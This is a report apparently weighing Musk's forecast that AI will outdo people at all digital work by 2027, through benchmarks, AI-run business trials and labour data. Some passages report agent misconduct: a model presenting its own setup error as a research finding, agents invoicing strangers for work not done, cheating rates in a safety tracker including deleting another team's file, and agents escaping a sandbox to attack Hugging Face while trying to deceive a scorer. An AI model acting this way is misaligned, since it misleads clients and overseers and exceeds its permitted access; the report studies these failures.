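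By July 2026 a client might have had to look more closely to find the faults. One brief asked for a new version of a client's engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone instead of the emerald-cut one. The Center for AI Safety judged Fable 5's ring much better than earlier models' attempts, but still unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. Someone glancing at the picture might miss that flaw, though a jeweller would notice it at once.

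The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took professionals longer, whereas on METR's software tasks agents do worse as the tasks get longer. A model may fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person can transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes a digital painting that would take an artist hours. METR's five-month projection for the end of 2027 is therefore almost no help in predicting whether AI will be able to design a good ring.

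### What would a score of 100% show?

AI could get a perfect score by matching one freelancer's work on each of 240 projects, without doing better on any of them. The freelancers were experienced, with an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork, but they weren't chosen for being the best in their fields. The benchmark therefore can't confirm the strict reading of Musk's forecast, which would also require AI to beat leading designers and film studios.

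The evaluators already collect better evidence. They grade each piece of work as worse than the professional's, as good, or better, and the automation rate combines the last two grades. Suppose they rated the AI's work better on 5% of projects, equal on 85% and worse on 10%. The automation rate would be 90%, but the freelancers' work would have been better twice as often as the AI's. The AI would have to win clearly more often than it lost to support even the broad reading, so the share of work graded "better" is the most important figure to publish.

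The benchmark also has an Elo rating, which takes overall quality into account and is fixed at 1,000 for the human work. Manus had a rating of 509 in October 2025, which implies that evaluators would prefer the human version about 17 times as often as Manus's. A system rated well above 1,000 would produce better work overall than these freelancers.

It would also help to know how often a second freelancer would pass the same test. A good designer who had only the written brief and couldn't ask questions might misjudge what the client wanted and fail. If second freelancers passed 80% of the time, an AI that passed 95% would be more reliable than a typical freelancer, even if its best work was no better than theirs. Without the freelancers' pass rate, it is hard to tell how far 41.3% is from parity.

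Cost matters less for judging the forecast. In the July tests, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, not far below the $200 that the median client paid. But cost does matter when comparing scores, because a developer can get a higher score by paying for the agent to make and check more drafts.

### Where will the score be at the end of 2027?

If the score keeps rising at its average pace from October 2025 to November 2026, about 3.2 percentage points a month, it would reach 85% by Musk's deadline. At the pace from July to November 2026, which was twice as fast, it would reach 100% in August 2027. But scores with a ceiling often follow an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of success multiply by a constant factor over equal periods. The odds on this benchmark rose 27-fold in the first year, and at that rate the score would be about 97% at the end of 2027.

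All three projections rely on scores from different set-ups. In the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics chip if it needed one, and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for improvement. The Center for AI Safety reports that this checking improved results, so part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better tools and bigger budgets. Developers can add a checking agent only once, although they may find similar improvements.

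The projects that AI still fails may also be harder for it than the ones it has already passed. If many of the remaining 141 require it to play a game in real time or hear a wrong note, progress could slow until models get much better at those skills. The work may also become harder to evaluate. Evaluators have had about 20 minutes per project, which was enough when most failures were obvious, but they could miss a structural mistake in polished building plans and pass work that an architect would reject.

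Still, the rise could continue or speed up. A straight line through the early records, from 2.5% to 4.2%, would have badly underestimated later scores. It is reasonable to expect a score much higher than 41.3% by the end of 2027, but the evidence doesn't support a precise forecast.

### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

AI does far better on OpenAI's GDPval. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and engineers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write the tasks, based on their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation compared AI work with human work without knowing which was which.

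In 2025, the best model won or tied just under half of these comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had won or tied 70.9% of them. The same model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

The two benchmarks test different kinds of work, which explains much of this gap. Many GDPval tasks end in a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval covers work shared by many professions, such as writing and searching the web. They removed most writing from their own benchmark. Its projects also take people more than twice as long on average as GDPval tasks, and often require several files that must be consistent with each other. A model may be able to write an excellent report on a building but not draw a floor plan that matches the client's sketch.

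The two scores also measure different things. GDPval's graders choose the better of two versions, so an AI can win with a flawed report if the professional's is worse. On the Index, the human version has already been checked as acceptable to a reasonable client, so the AI has to meet that standard too. Neither benchmark is wrong, but averaging their scores would be a mistake. If AI beat professionals at office documents and lost to them at animation, whether the forecast held on the broad reading would depend on how much digital work is of each kind.

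Newer GDPval results are less useful for judging Musk's forecast. Mowshowitz notes that Claude Opus 5.5 still ranks above Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, a version that compares models with each other. Fable 5.2 scores nearly twice as high on the Index, so the two benchmarks measure different strengths. But ranking the models doesn't show whether either of them beats a professional. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish new blind comparisons with people and report wins separately from ties.

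### AI as an employee

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements for employees. Epoch AI would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for changes if an employee had submitted it, and the paper explains that the score doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the work.

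A careful colleague would probably have caught some of the mistakes. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about those models. In general, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment.

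Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is good evidence of parity on a small task, but it comes from a single employer that wrote the requirements itself. The results also don't show how often Epoch's staff would meet every requirement on a first attempt.

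### Making an image and satisfying a client

In design work, an attractive AI-generated picture can hide a failure to do what the client asked. One client on the Index wanted a floor plan, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture of a bathroom with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was misshapen and had no surface textures, so a client who approved the picture would not have had a usable design.

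An open request is much easier to satisfy. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, asked Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could for his newsletter. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he shares the resulting video, which the model made without feedback, and praises its creativity and judgment. But Mollick let the model choose the subject and style, so it could pick something it was good at. He also thinks AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

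Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 the narrower task of designing a graphic in the organisation's own style, with many examples to follow. The model included so much information that the graphic was hard to read, while a staff designer made a clean, simple chart. A graphic designer quoted in Adobe's *How AI is redistributing creative work* (2026) attributes the difference to years of knowing the subject and what the people commissioning the work will like. Adobe sells design software, so it has an interest in reassuring designers, but the Epoch AI example fits that explanation.

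Designers also learn what a client wants by showing drafts. A client may not know that she dislikes a typeface until she sees it, and may then ask for something "warmer" without being able to explain what she means. Neither GDPval nor the Index tests this, because both judge only finished work. There also seem to be no blind trials comparing the newest AI models with professional designers on interfaces, graphics or product models through several rounds of changes.

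Such a trial would be fairly simple to run. A hundred clients could each give the same brief to an AI and a designer, without knowing which was which. They would communicate with both only in writing and could ask for up to three rounds of changes. Specialists would check that the files worked, so a faked picture couldn't win. The AI would be better than typical designers if clients clearly preferred its final versions and it didn't need more rounds of changes. To meet the strict reading, it would have to do the same against leading design studios, which can put several specialists on one brief.

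## Which digital tasks do people still do better?

If people still reliably do even one digital task better than AI on 31 December 2027, Musk's forecast is wrong on the strict reading, though a single exception would hardly matter on the broad one. As of late 2026, the most likely exceptions are reading complicated pictures, sticking to the facts and running a business for a long time, but few tests have compared the newest models with people at any of these.

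### What makes a counterexample fair?

A fair counterexample should be entirely digital and clearly scored, and it should be a kind of task with a supply of new examples rather than one trivial quirk. It would be serious if models kept miscounting partly hidden objects in all sorts of photographs, because insurers and shopkeepers need such counts. It would matter much less if every model said "five" when shown one doctored photograph of a hand with six fingers, since nobody needs that answer.

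For a task to count as a counterexample, AI must also still fail at it after its developers have made a reasonable effort. In July 2026, no leading model on the official leaderboard could get past the first level of one game in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the game once the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. The model could already solve the game, so the game was not a counterexample.

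### Easy questions that models get wrong

The best collection of possible counterexamples so far is a benchmark that Google researchers published in November 2026 (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, *Humanity's First Exam*). It has 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 groups of four closely related questions. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered each question six times, without tools such as web search or code.

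The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. To measure consistency, the researchers estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

These figures overstate how often AI gets easy questions wrong, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the questions weren't chosen for those models' particular weaknesses.

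People did worse than the best models on a single try. Four people answered one question from each group using only pen and paper, and they got 90.8% right. That was after the researchers had already removed questions that more than one of the four got wrong. Nobody tested people's consistency, but if their mistakes were random, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that typical people are more reliable than GPT-6.2 Astra. The strict reading of the forecast depends on the best people, though, and a careful person with time to check would probably get nearly everything right.

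GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes are also consistent rather than random. Its scores imply that it failed about 11 questions nearly every time and almost never failed the others. It could answer other questions in the same groups, so most of these failures are specific to a question rather than to a whole kind of task. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and the models rarely failed the other three.

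About 73% of all wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction, or by miscounting. Kelly and colleagues used an AI model to classify the mistakes by cause, and a second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases. Extra reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only three on visual ones. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions.

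Pictures are therefore a good place to start looking for a counterexample. A test could show an AI photographs of tangled cables and ask which cable runs to which socket. The AI should be allowed to use software that enlarges or measures parts of the image, which this benchmark didn't permit. If it still did worse than people on new photographs, it would have failed at a useful digital task.

### How small errors add up

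An error rate that hardly matters for one question can ruin a long job. If each step has an independent chance *e* of a mistake that spoils the result, the chance of completing *n* steps without one is (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps would fail at nearly two-thirds of 100-step jobs. If it noticed and fixed nine in ten of its mistakes, it would complete 90% of them. People also depend on checking their work, since few could do 100 steps without a mistake. A person who makes more mistakes than an AI can still do better work if she catches a larger share of them.

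Real mistakes are also not independent. If they were, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its error rate of 2.2%, would have answered 16 questions in a row correctly only 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time. Because its failures cluster on a few questions, it may do better on most long jobs than the formula predicts. However, it will always fail a job that requires it to read a diagram it always misreads.

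### Learning an unfamiliar game

In the spring of 2026, games without instructions looked like an excellent example of a digital task that people still did better than AI. In ARC-AGI-3, a player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time, and 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score was 0.51% at the launch in March and 7.78% in July.

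GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 at the beginning of September, using software that gives a model more help than the benchmark's standard software. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It scored only 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model keep its own notes but not its full reasoning. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the more helpful software and 70.3% with the standard software.

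Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the September result to the software around the model. That objection is reasonable when comparing models, but it isn't a reason to discount the score when judging Musk's forecast. AI is therefore better than typical people at these games. It is less clear whether AI beats the best players, because the published comparison is with the median person.

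The games are also simpler than commercial ones, with small grids and unlimited time to think between moves. A better test for the end of 2027 would be a new action game that nobody outside the studio had played. AI and skilled players would get the same hours to learn it, then compete on levels that neither had seen.

### Films, ordinary software and facts

The evidence about films is indirect. Humanity's First Exam uses still images, and following a film also requires tracking movement, sound and what each character knows. To compare AI with people, a distributor could show an unreleased film once to an audience and once to an AI, then ask both the same questions about the plot, the motives and the jokes. Most adults can follow an ordinary thriller, so an AI that did clearly worse than the audience would fail the broad reading's standard for this task too.

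Operating ordinary software is probably a weaker candidate for a task that people still do better. In two tests of AI-run businesses in 2026, agents used browsers, email and payment accounts without human help. They may still struggle with crowded screens, such as the timeline of a video-editing program, where users must judge small differences in position. The fairest comparison would use a program new to both the agents and the people.

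Kelly and colleagues also provide some evidence on Marcus's complaint that machines make things up. In about 8% of the wrong answers they studied, the model had either answered a more familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. People do this too. When the researchers asked people about an event that had never happened, three out of four named a real treaty. Models also don't reliably warn users when they may be wrong. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in only 7% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 39% for Anthropic's.

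A test of factual accuracy should let both people and AI systems look things up. Professional researchers and several AI systems could each write several hundred short reports on obscure subjects, with the same search tools and deadlines, and fact-checkers could count the invented statements. If the best researchers invented almost nothing and every AI system invented something in one report out of 50, people would still be better at a task that matters in nearly every office.

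### Running a business

AI has done badly at running businesses, though it isn't clear that people would have done much better under the same conditions. On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave three leading models $1,000 for each of five online businesses. The models had to think of the businesses themselves and run them without human help. All 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89, but made no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a business selling funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503.

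Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar trial from September, in which seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours. They earned nothing. One sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and another paused itself for more than 40 hours in a row. Neither trial compared the models with people, and most people would also lose money in the first three days of a new business. The false invoices are better evidence against AI than the losses, because few honest business owners would send them.

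In a longer trial at a café in Stockholm, an agent based on Google's Gemini hired the staff and ordered supplies while people served the customers. Between mid-April and mid-May 2026 it spent over $16,000 and took in $5,700, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Some of the money went on setting up, but the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suggested that it forgot old orders once they no longer fit into the text it could consider at once. Keeping track of orders is a digital task that any competent manager can do.

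The comparison would be fairer if AI and experienced managers each ran the same simulated shop, with the same suppliers and customers and a year of trading compressed into a few days. If the managers went through several simulations and made more money in most of them, and AI developers couldn't close the gap after studying the results, that would be a strong counterexample to Musk's forecast.

### Can a system that cheats do the task?

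Agents sometimes find a way to appear successful without doing the work properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often this happens across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table shows the rates for some models.

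| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could be from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

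A run in which the agent cheated should count as a failure, because the client doesn't get what she asked for, but it doesn't show that the system can never do the task. An AI that did better work than any professional in 99 runs and cheated in the hundredth might still be superhuman at writing advertisements, where a client can discard a bad result, but not at managing a company's backups, where one deleted file can do more harm than 99 good runs make up for. People also cut corners, but Gray Swan doesn't report how often, so a fair test would have to measure how often professionals cheat in the same scenarios.

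The high rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash don't count against Musk's forecast as long as another system can do the work honestly, but they do mean that judges must check how an AI got its result. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

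### How quickly have past counterexamples fallen?

The obvious reply to any list of AI's weaknesses is Rauch's remark that people were running out of things AI can't do. AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 support him, rising from under 1% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September. The annual competition on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles is limited to programs that can run offline, and its winning score on the private puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in December 2026. A case against Musk's forecast that relied on either benchmark would have failed within about a year.

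This is a good reason not to assume that any one weakness from 2026 will survive until the end of 2027. But the strict reading requires all of them to disappear, along with any that people discover in the meantime. Suppose there were 20 known weaknesses, each with an independent 90% chance of disappearing by the deadline. The chance of all 20 disappearing would be only 12%. One better model can remove several weaknesses at once, which would raise that chance, but new weaknesses would lower it.

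People have also kept finding new weaknesses in AI models. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in mid-2026, when models could already solve famous math problems, and still found simple pictures that most models misread. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and its tasks, which require inventing new ideas, may reveal more weaknesses.

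## What could jobs, prices and productivity show?

Researchers need months to compare AI with professionals fairly, but employers make a rough comparison whenever they decide whether to hire someone. If AI did every digital task better and more cheaply than people, anyone still paying a person for purely digital work would be getting worse work at a higher price, so hiring, wages and prices should change. By late 2026, there were fewer openings for young people in some digital jobs, but no sign that employers were replacing professionals in general.

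### From better work to lower pay

Suppose a firm pays a bookkeeper $4,000 a month. An agent that could do her job costs $500 a month to run, and checking and insuring its work costs another $1,000. Its books contain fewer mistakes, which is worth $200 a month to the firm. Switching to the agent would leave the firm $2,700 a month better off. In general, a firm gains by switching if

*w* + *g* > *c* + *k*

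where *w* is the worker's pay, *g* is the extra value of the AI's work, *c* is the cost of running the agent, and *k* is the cost of checking and insuring its work.

The bookkeeper could keep her job by taking a pay cut to $1,300 a month or less, because above that the firm would do better with the agent. So if good agents were cheap and plentiful, pay for purely digital work should fall even where people kept their jobs.

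Musk's forecast requires only that *g* be above zero for every digital task, so it could come true even if AI were too expensive for most employers to adopt. For example, Claude Fable 5's spending limit on the Remote Labor Index was three-quarters of the median freelancer's fee, which would leave little money to check its work.

### What could hold the effects back

Firms may be slow to switch even to a better, cheaper agent. If reorganising the bookkeeping cost $30,000, the firm would need 11 months to recover the money, and a manager who expected better agents next year might wait.

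Licensing and liability can keep people employed no matter how good AI is. A company's accounts may need a qualified auditor's signature, and someone has to be accountable if they are wrong. AI could do all the digital work in an audit while the client still paid the auditor about the same fee.

Computing capacity may also run short. If AI could do the work of 50 million people but data centres could run only enough agents to replace five million, employers would bid up the price of agents until most found it cheaper to hire people. The agents would go to the most valuable work, and most wages might hardly change.

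Cheaper work can also create new demand. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) weighs this against the replacement of workers and concludes that studies can't yet determine the total effect on jobs, partly because firms still make only modest use of AI. If software became much cheaper, customers would order more of it, which would help programmers as long as some of the extra work needed people. But if AI were better and cheaper at every digital task, it could do the extra programming too, and the new jobs would have to be in physical work or in work where customers want a human. Most occupations include some important work that people can't do remotely, so the forecast could come true without mass unemployment. Its effects should be clearest in the few occupations that are entirely digital.

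### Young workers in the United States

The most closely watched evidence is about early-career workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect.

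From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it is not the share of jobs lost.

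Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Base pay hardly responded, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

We would expect this if AI did some of the routine work that firms used to give beginners. If AI outperformed typical professionals, experienced workers should have done worse too. Either AI had not reached that level by mid-2026, or employers had not yet acted on it.

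AI may not be the main cause of the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that job postings in exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Interest rates were starting to rise then, which tends to discourage hiring. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where Brynjolfsson and his co-authors work, replied that after accounting for each firm's overall changes in employment, the decline became noticeable only in 2024. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

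Working from home is harder to rule out as an explanation. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied 243 million hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking countries. Once they separated exposure to AI from exposure to remote work, the effect of AI on junior hiring largely disappeared, according to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found remains after a similar adjustment, which used some of Lambert and Schindler's data. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can do.

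Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Large firms and exposed occupations also make up a larger share of their sample than of the economy as a whole.

### France and Canada

French firms have also cut back on hiring young people, but fewer of their young employees are leaving. *Generative AI* (2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combines official records of hires and departures with a Banque de France survey of how firms use AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5% in the least exposed. That is about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the most exposed group. Departures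 from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively.

When hires and departures both fall, the number of people in work may not change much. Headcount at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from headcount at other firms. The study's main weakness is that worry about the job market could produce the same pattern, since people stay in their jobs when they doubt they will find another. The study also used a language model to assess which occupations were exposed to AI, so the ranking reflects what AI might do rather than what firms use it for.

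The Canadian evidence against an AI effect is stronger. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by Mehdi and Frenette of Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The study couldn't separate the effects of AI from those of the recovery after the pandemic, rapid population changes or trade tensions with the United States. A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

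Royer and Tapp (2026) report in *The Weakest Link* that much of Canada's unemployment problem is among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Few teenagers compete with AI for work as translators or analysts. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* finds that almost 90% of the Canadian firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment, but it also describes a large decline in hiring for jobs that involve a lot of coding, so programming may be an exception.

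### Use, profits and productivity

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, and over 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. The main weakness of this survey is that it counts a firm where one person tries a chatbot the same as one that uses AI to do its accounts. Results also depend heavily on definitions. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed some 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France and found that two-thirds used generative AI, but they included experimental use and left out firms with fewer than 20 employees.

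Gallup, which surveys workers instead of firms, reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that in the third quarter, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. Employees may not remember or admit how much they use it, and the figures don't show what they use it for. Still, if AI were better than people at nearly all digital work and employers knew it, far more than 16% of employees would presumably use it every day.

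In McKinsey's survey of companies, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% reported that AI had affected their operating profit at all, the same share as before. These are managers' estimates, which are unreliable because a company can't observe what it would have earned without AI. The share could also stay flat even if the companies that already benefited now benefit more. On a different question, Genre and Parpais found that 31% of French firms using generative AI had already seen productivity gains. Those firms expected larger gains and moderate job losses over the next three years, but no significant fall in their selling prices.

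National productivity figures are no more encouraging for Musk. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimates total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital:

growth in productivity = growth in output − α × growth in capital − (1 − α) × growth in labour

Here α is capital's share of income. The bank updated its estimates in August 2026. Marcus quotes a Bloomberg comment that the results were "not pretty" and that labour and capital had produced much better growth in the dot-com years.

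The estimate is a remainder, so any error in measuring output, labour or capital ends up in it. New data centres also count as capital before they produce much, which can temporarily lower measured productivity. And an average for the whole economy can hide a large change in one part of it. If AI made industries that account for 5% of the economy 20% more productive, the national figure would rise by only about 1%.

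### Five indicators to follow

**Job postings in fully remote occupations** would probably change first. If the forecast came true and AI was cheap, postings for programmers and financial analysts, including senior ones, should fall steeply compared with those for nurses and electricians. Job sites can publish figures within days. But interest rates also affect postings, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) warn in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that AI may lead employers to advertise more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill. Counting actual employees would be better, and the team plans to update its payroll results every month.

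**Freelance prices and volume** could change almost as quickly, because a client can use a freelancer for one logo and AI for the next without dismissing anyone. If the forecast is right, even the most highly rated freelancers should win fewer jobs and charge less for them. Freelance sites have this information immediately, but outsiders may have to wait for quarterly reports. Average prices can mislead, because if clients gave AI all the easy jobs, the average price of the remaining ones could rise while the market shrank. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking freelancers for new quotes on the same set of briefs every few months. Freelancers who use AI themselves may also lower their prices because the work takes them less time.

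If the forecast is true, **the wages of translators or programmers** should fall relative to those of similarly educated people whose work isn't digital. Official American wage figures for each occupation appear about a year late and combine three years of survey responses, so a sudden fall at the end of 2027 might not be obvious until 2029. Average wages can also mislead. Suppose a firm has five junior programmers on $80,000 and five senior ones on $160,000. If it loses three juniors, average pay rises from $120,000 to about $137,000, although nobody has had a raise. Translators' pay is also a poor guide to recent progress because machine translation was competing with them long before ChatGPT.

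**Output per hour in software and publishing** should rise very quickly if a few employees can direct agents that do better work than a whole department. There are already signs of a rise. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has been falling in France and the United States while the value the industry produces has been rising. But firms may be cutting staff they didn't need or sending work abroad, and an AI that only helped programmers would have the same effect. Detailed annual figures usually take several months to appear, so the 2027 figures might be ready for a verdict in June 2028, but the 2028 figures would not.

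**AI companies' revenue** should grow as employers shift spending from wages to agents. Listed companies report revenue within weeks of each quarter's end. But it would be hard to know how much to expect. Americans earn roughly $12 trillion a year in wages, and Dingel and Neiman estimate that 46% of wages go to jobs that people can do from home, which would be about $5.5 trillion. If AI took over a tenth of this work at a tenth of the cost, AI companies would earn only $55 billion a year from it.

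OpenAI alone was bringing in about $50 billion a year by the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Much of that comes from people who use a chatbot to help with their work or for fun, so the total doesn't show how many workers AI has replaced. The total also depends on accounting choices. In September, news reports put it at $70 billion, a figure that counted sales through partners in full, as Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

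Layoff announcements are less useful than any of these five. Companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons, as the DG Trésor paper points out.

### Would flat figures prove Musk wrong?

Musk forecast what AI "will be able to" do, so flat figures for jobs, prices and productivity can't refute him on their own. And if AI first reached the predicted level in November 2027, almost no employer could have reorganised around it by 31 December, so December's employment figures would reflect decisions about older, weaker systems.

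But the more AI can do, the less plausible it is that slow adoption explains a lack of economic effects. Firms adopt new technology slowly partly because somebody has to redesign the work, connect the software, train the staff and persuade the board. Most of those are digital tasks. An AI that was superhuman at "anything digital" would do them better than the best consultants, and would sell its own services better than any human salesperson. Licensing rules and a shortage of computing power would still slow it down, but it should spread much faster than electricity or the personal computer did. New firms could also use it from the start, with no existing staff to replace.

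How much flat figures count against the forecast therefore depends on when they appear. Suppose flat figures at the deadline were 80% likely if AI had reached the predicted level and 95% likely if it had not. Someone who began with even odds that AI had reached it should then lower that chance only to 46%. If flat figures a year later were 30% likely in the first case and 90% likely in the second, the chance would fall from 50% to 25%. These numbers are illustrative, but a quiet labour market would probably be weak evidence in December 2027 and much stronger evidence in December 2028.

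That later evidence would not arrive in time for a verdict in June 2028. Until then, flat figures would be most informative in fields with few barriers, such as freelance illustration and commercial translation. Suppose affordable systems were said to have outperformed professionals in these fields since the summer of 2027. If experienced freelancers were still selling as much unaided work at the same prices in the spring of 2028, it would be reasonable to doubt that claim.

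### What would be hard to explain any other way?

Falling employment or pay wouldn't by itself show that AI had become better than professionals, because customers will also buy worse work if it is cheap enough. A shopkeeper may accept a mediocre AI translation for a few cents even though she knows a translator would do it better. Many translators could lose their livelihoods this way even if AI were still worse than them at translation.

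Clients choosing AI when it had no price advantage would be much stronger evidence that it did better work. Suppose experienced translators cut their rates to match the cost of AI, including any checking, and publishers who could judge the work well and were in no hurry still chose AI. The most likely reason would be quality. If AI were better than experienced professionals, their employment should also be falling at least as fast as that of beginners, which had not happened in the United States by June 2026.

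Insurance prices could provide similar evidence. If an insurer charged less to cover contracts drafted by AI alone than those drafted by experienced lawyers, it would be because it expected to pay less for the AI's mistakes. It would need some years of claims to be confident of that, so such prices are unlikely to appear by mid-2028.

If clients in most unlicensed digital fields chose AI over people at equal prices, this would be strong evidence for the broad reading. It couldn't establish the strict reading, because a small studio could still make better film titles than any AI without this showing up in national statistics.

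## How likely is it, going by Musk's record and other forecasts?

Economic figures will be little help in judging Musk's forecast before 2028, so for now people can only estimate its chances. Musk has been predicting when AI will overtake people since at least 2017. Two of his dates have passed, and he was wrong both times. That is a good reason not to rely on his word, but many careful forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. People who follow AI closely put the chance of something like Musk's forecast coming true at anywhere from below one in five to about two in three.

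### The dates Musk has given

| When | What he predicted | His date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | AI better than people at everything | 2030 to 2040 | Not yet due |
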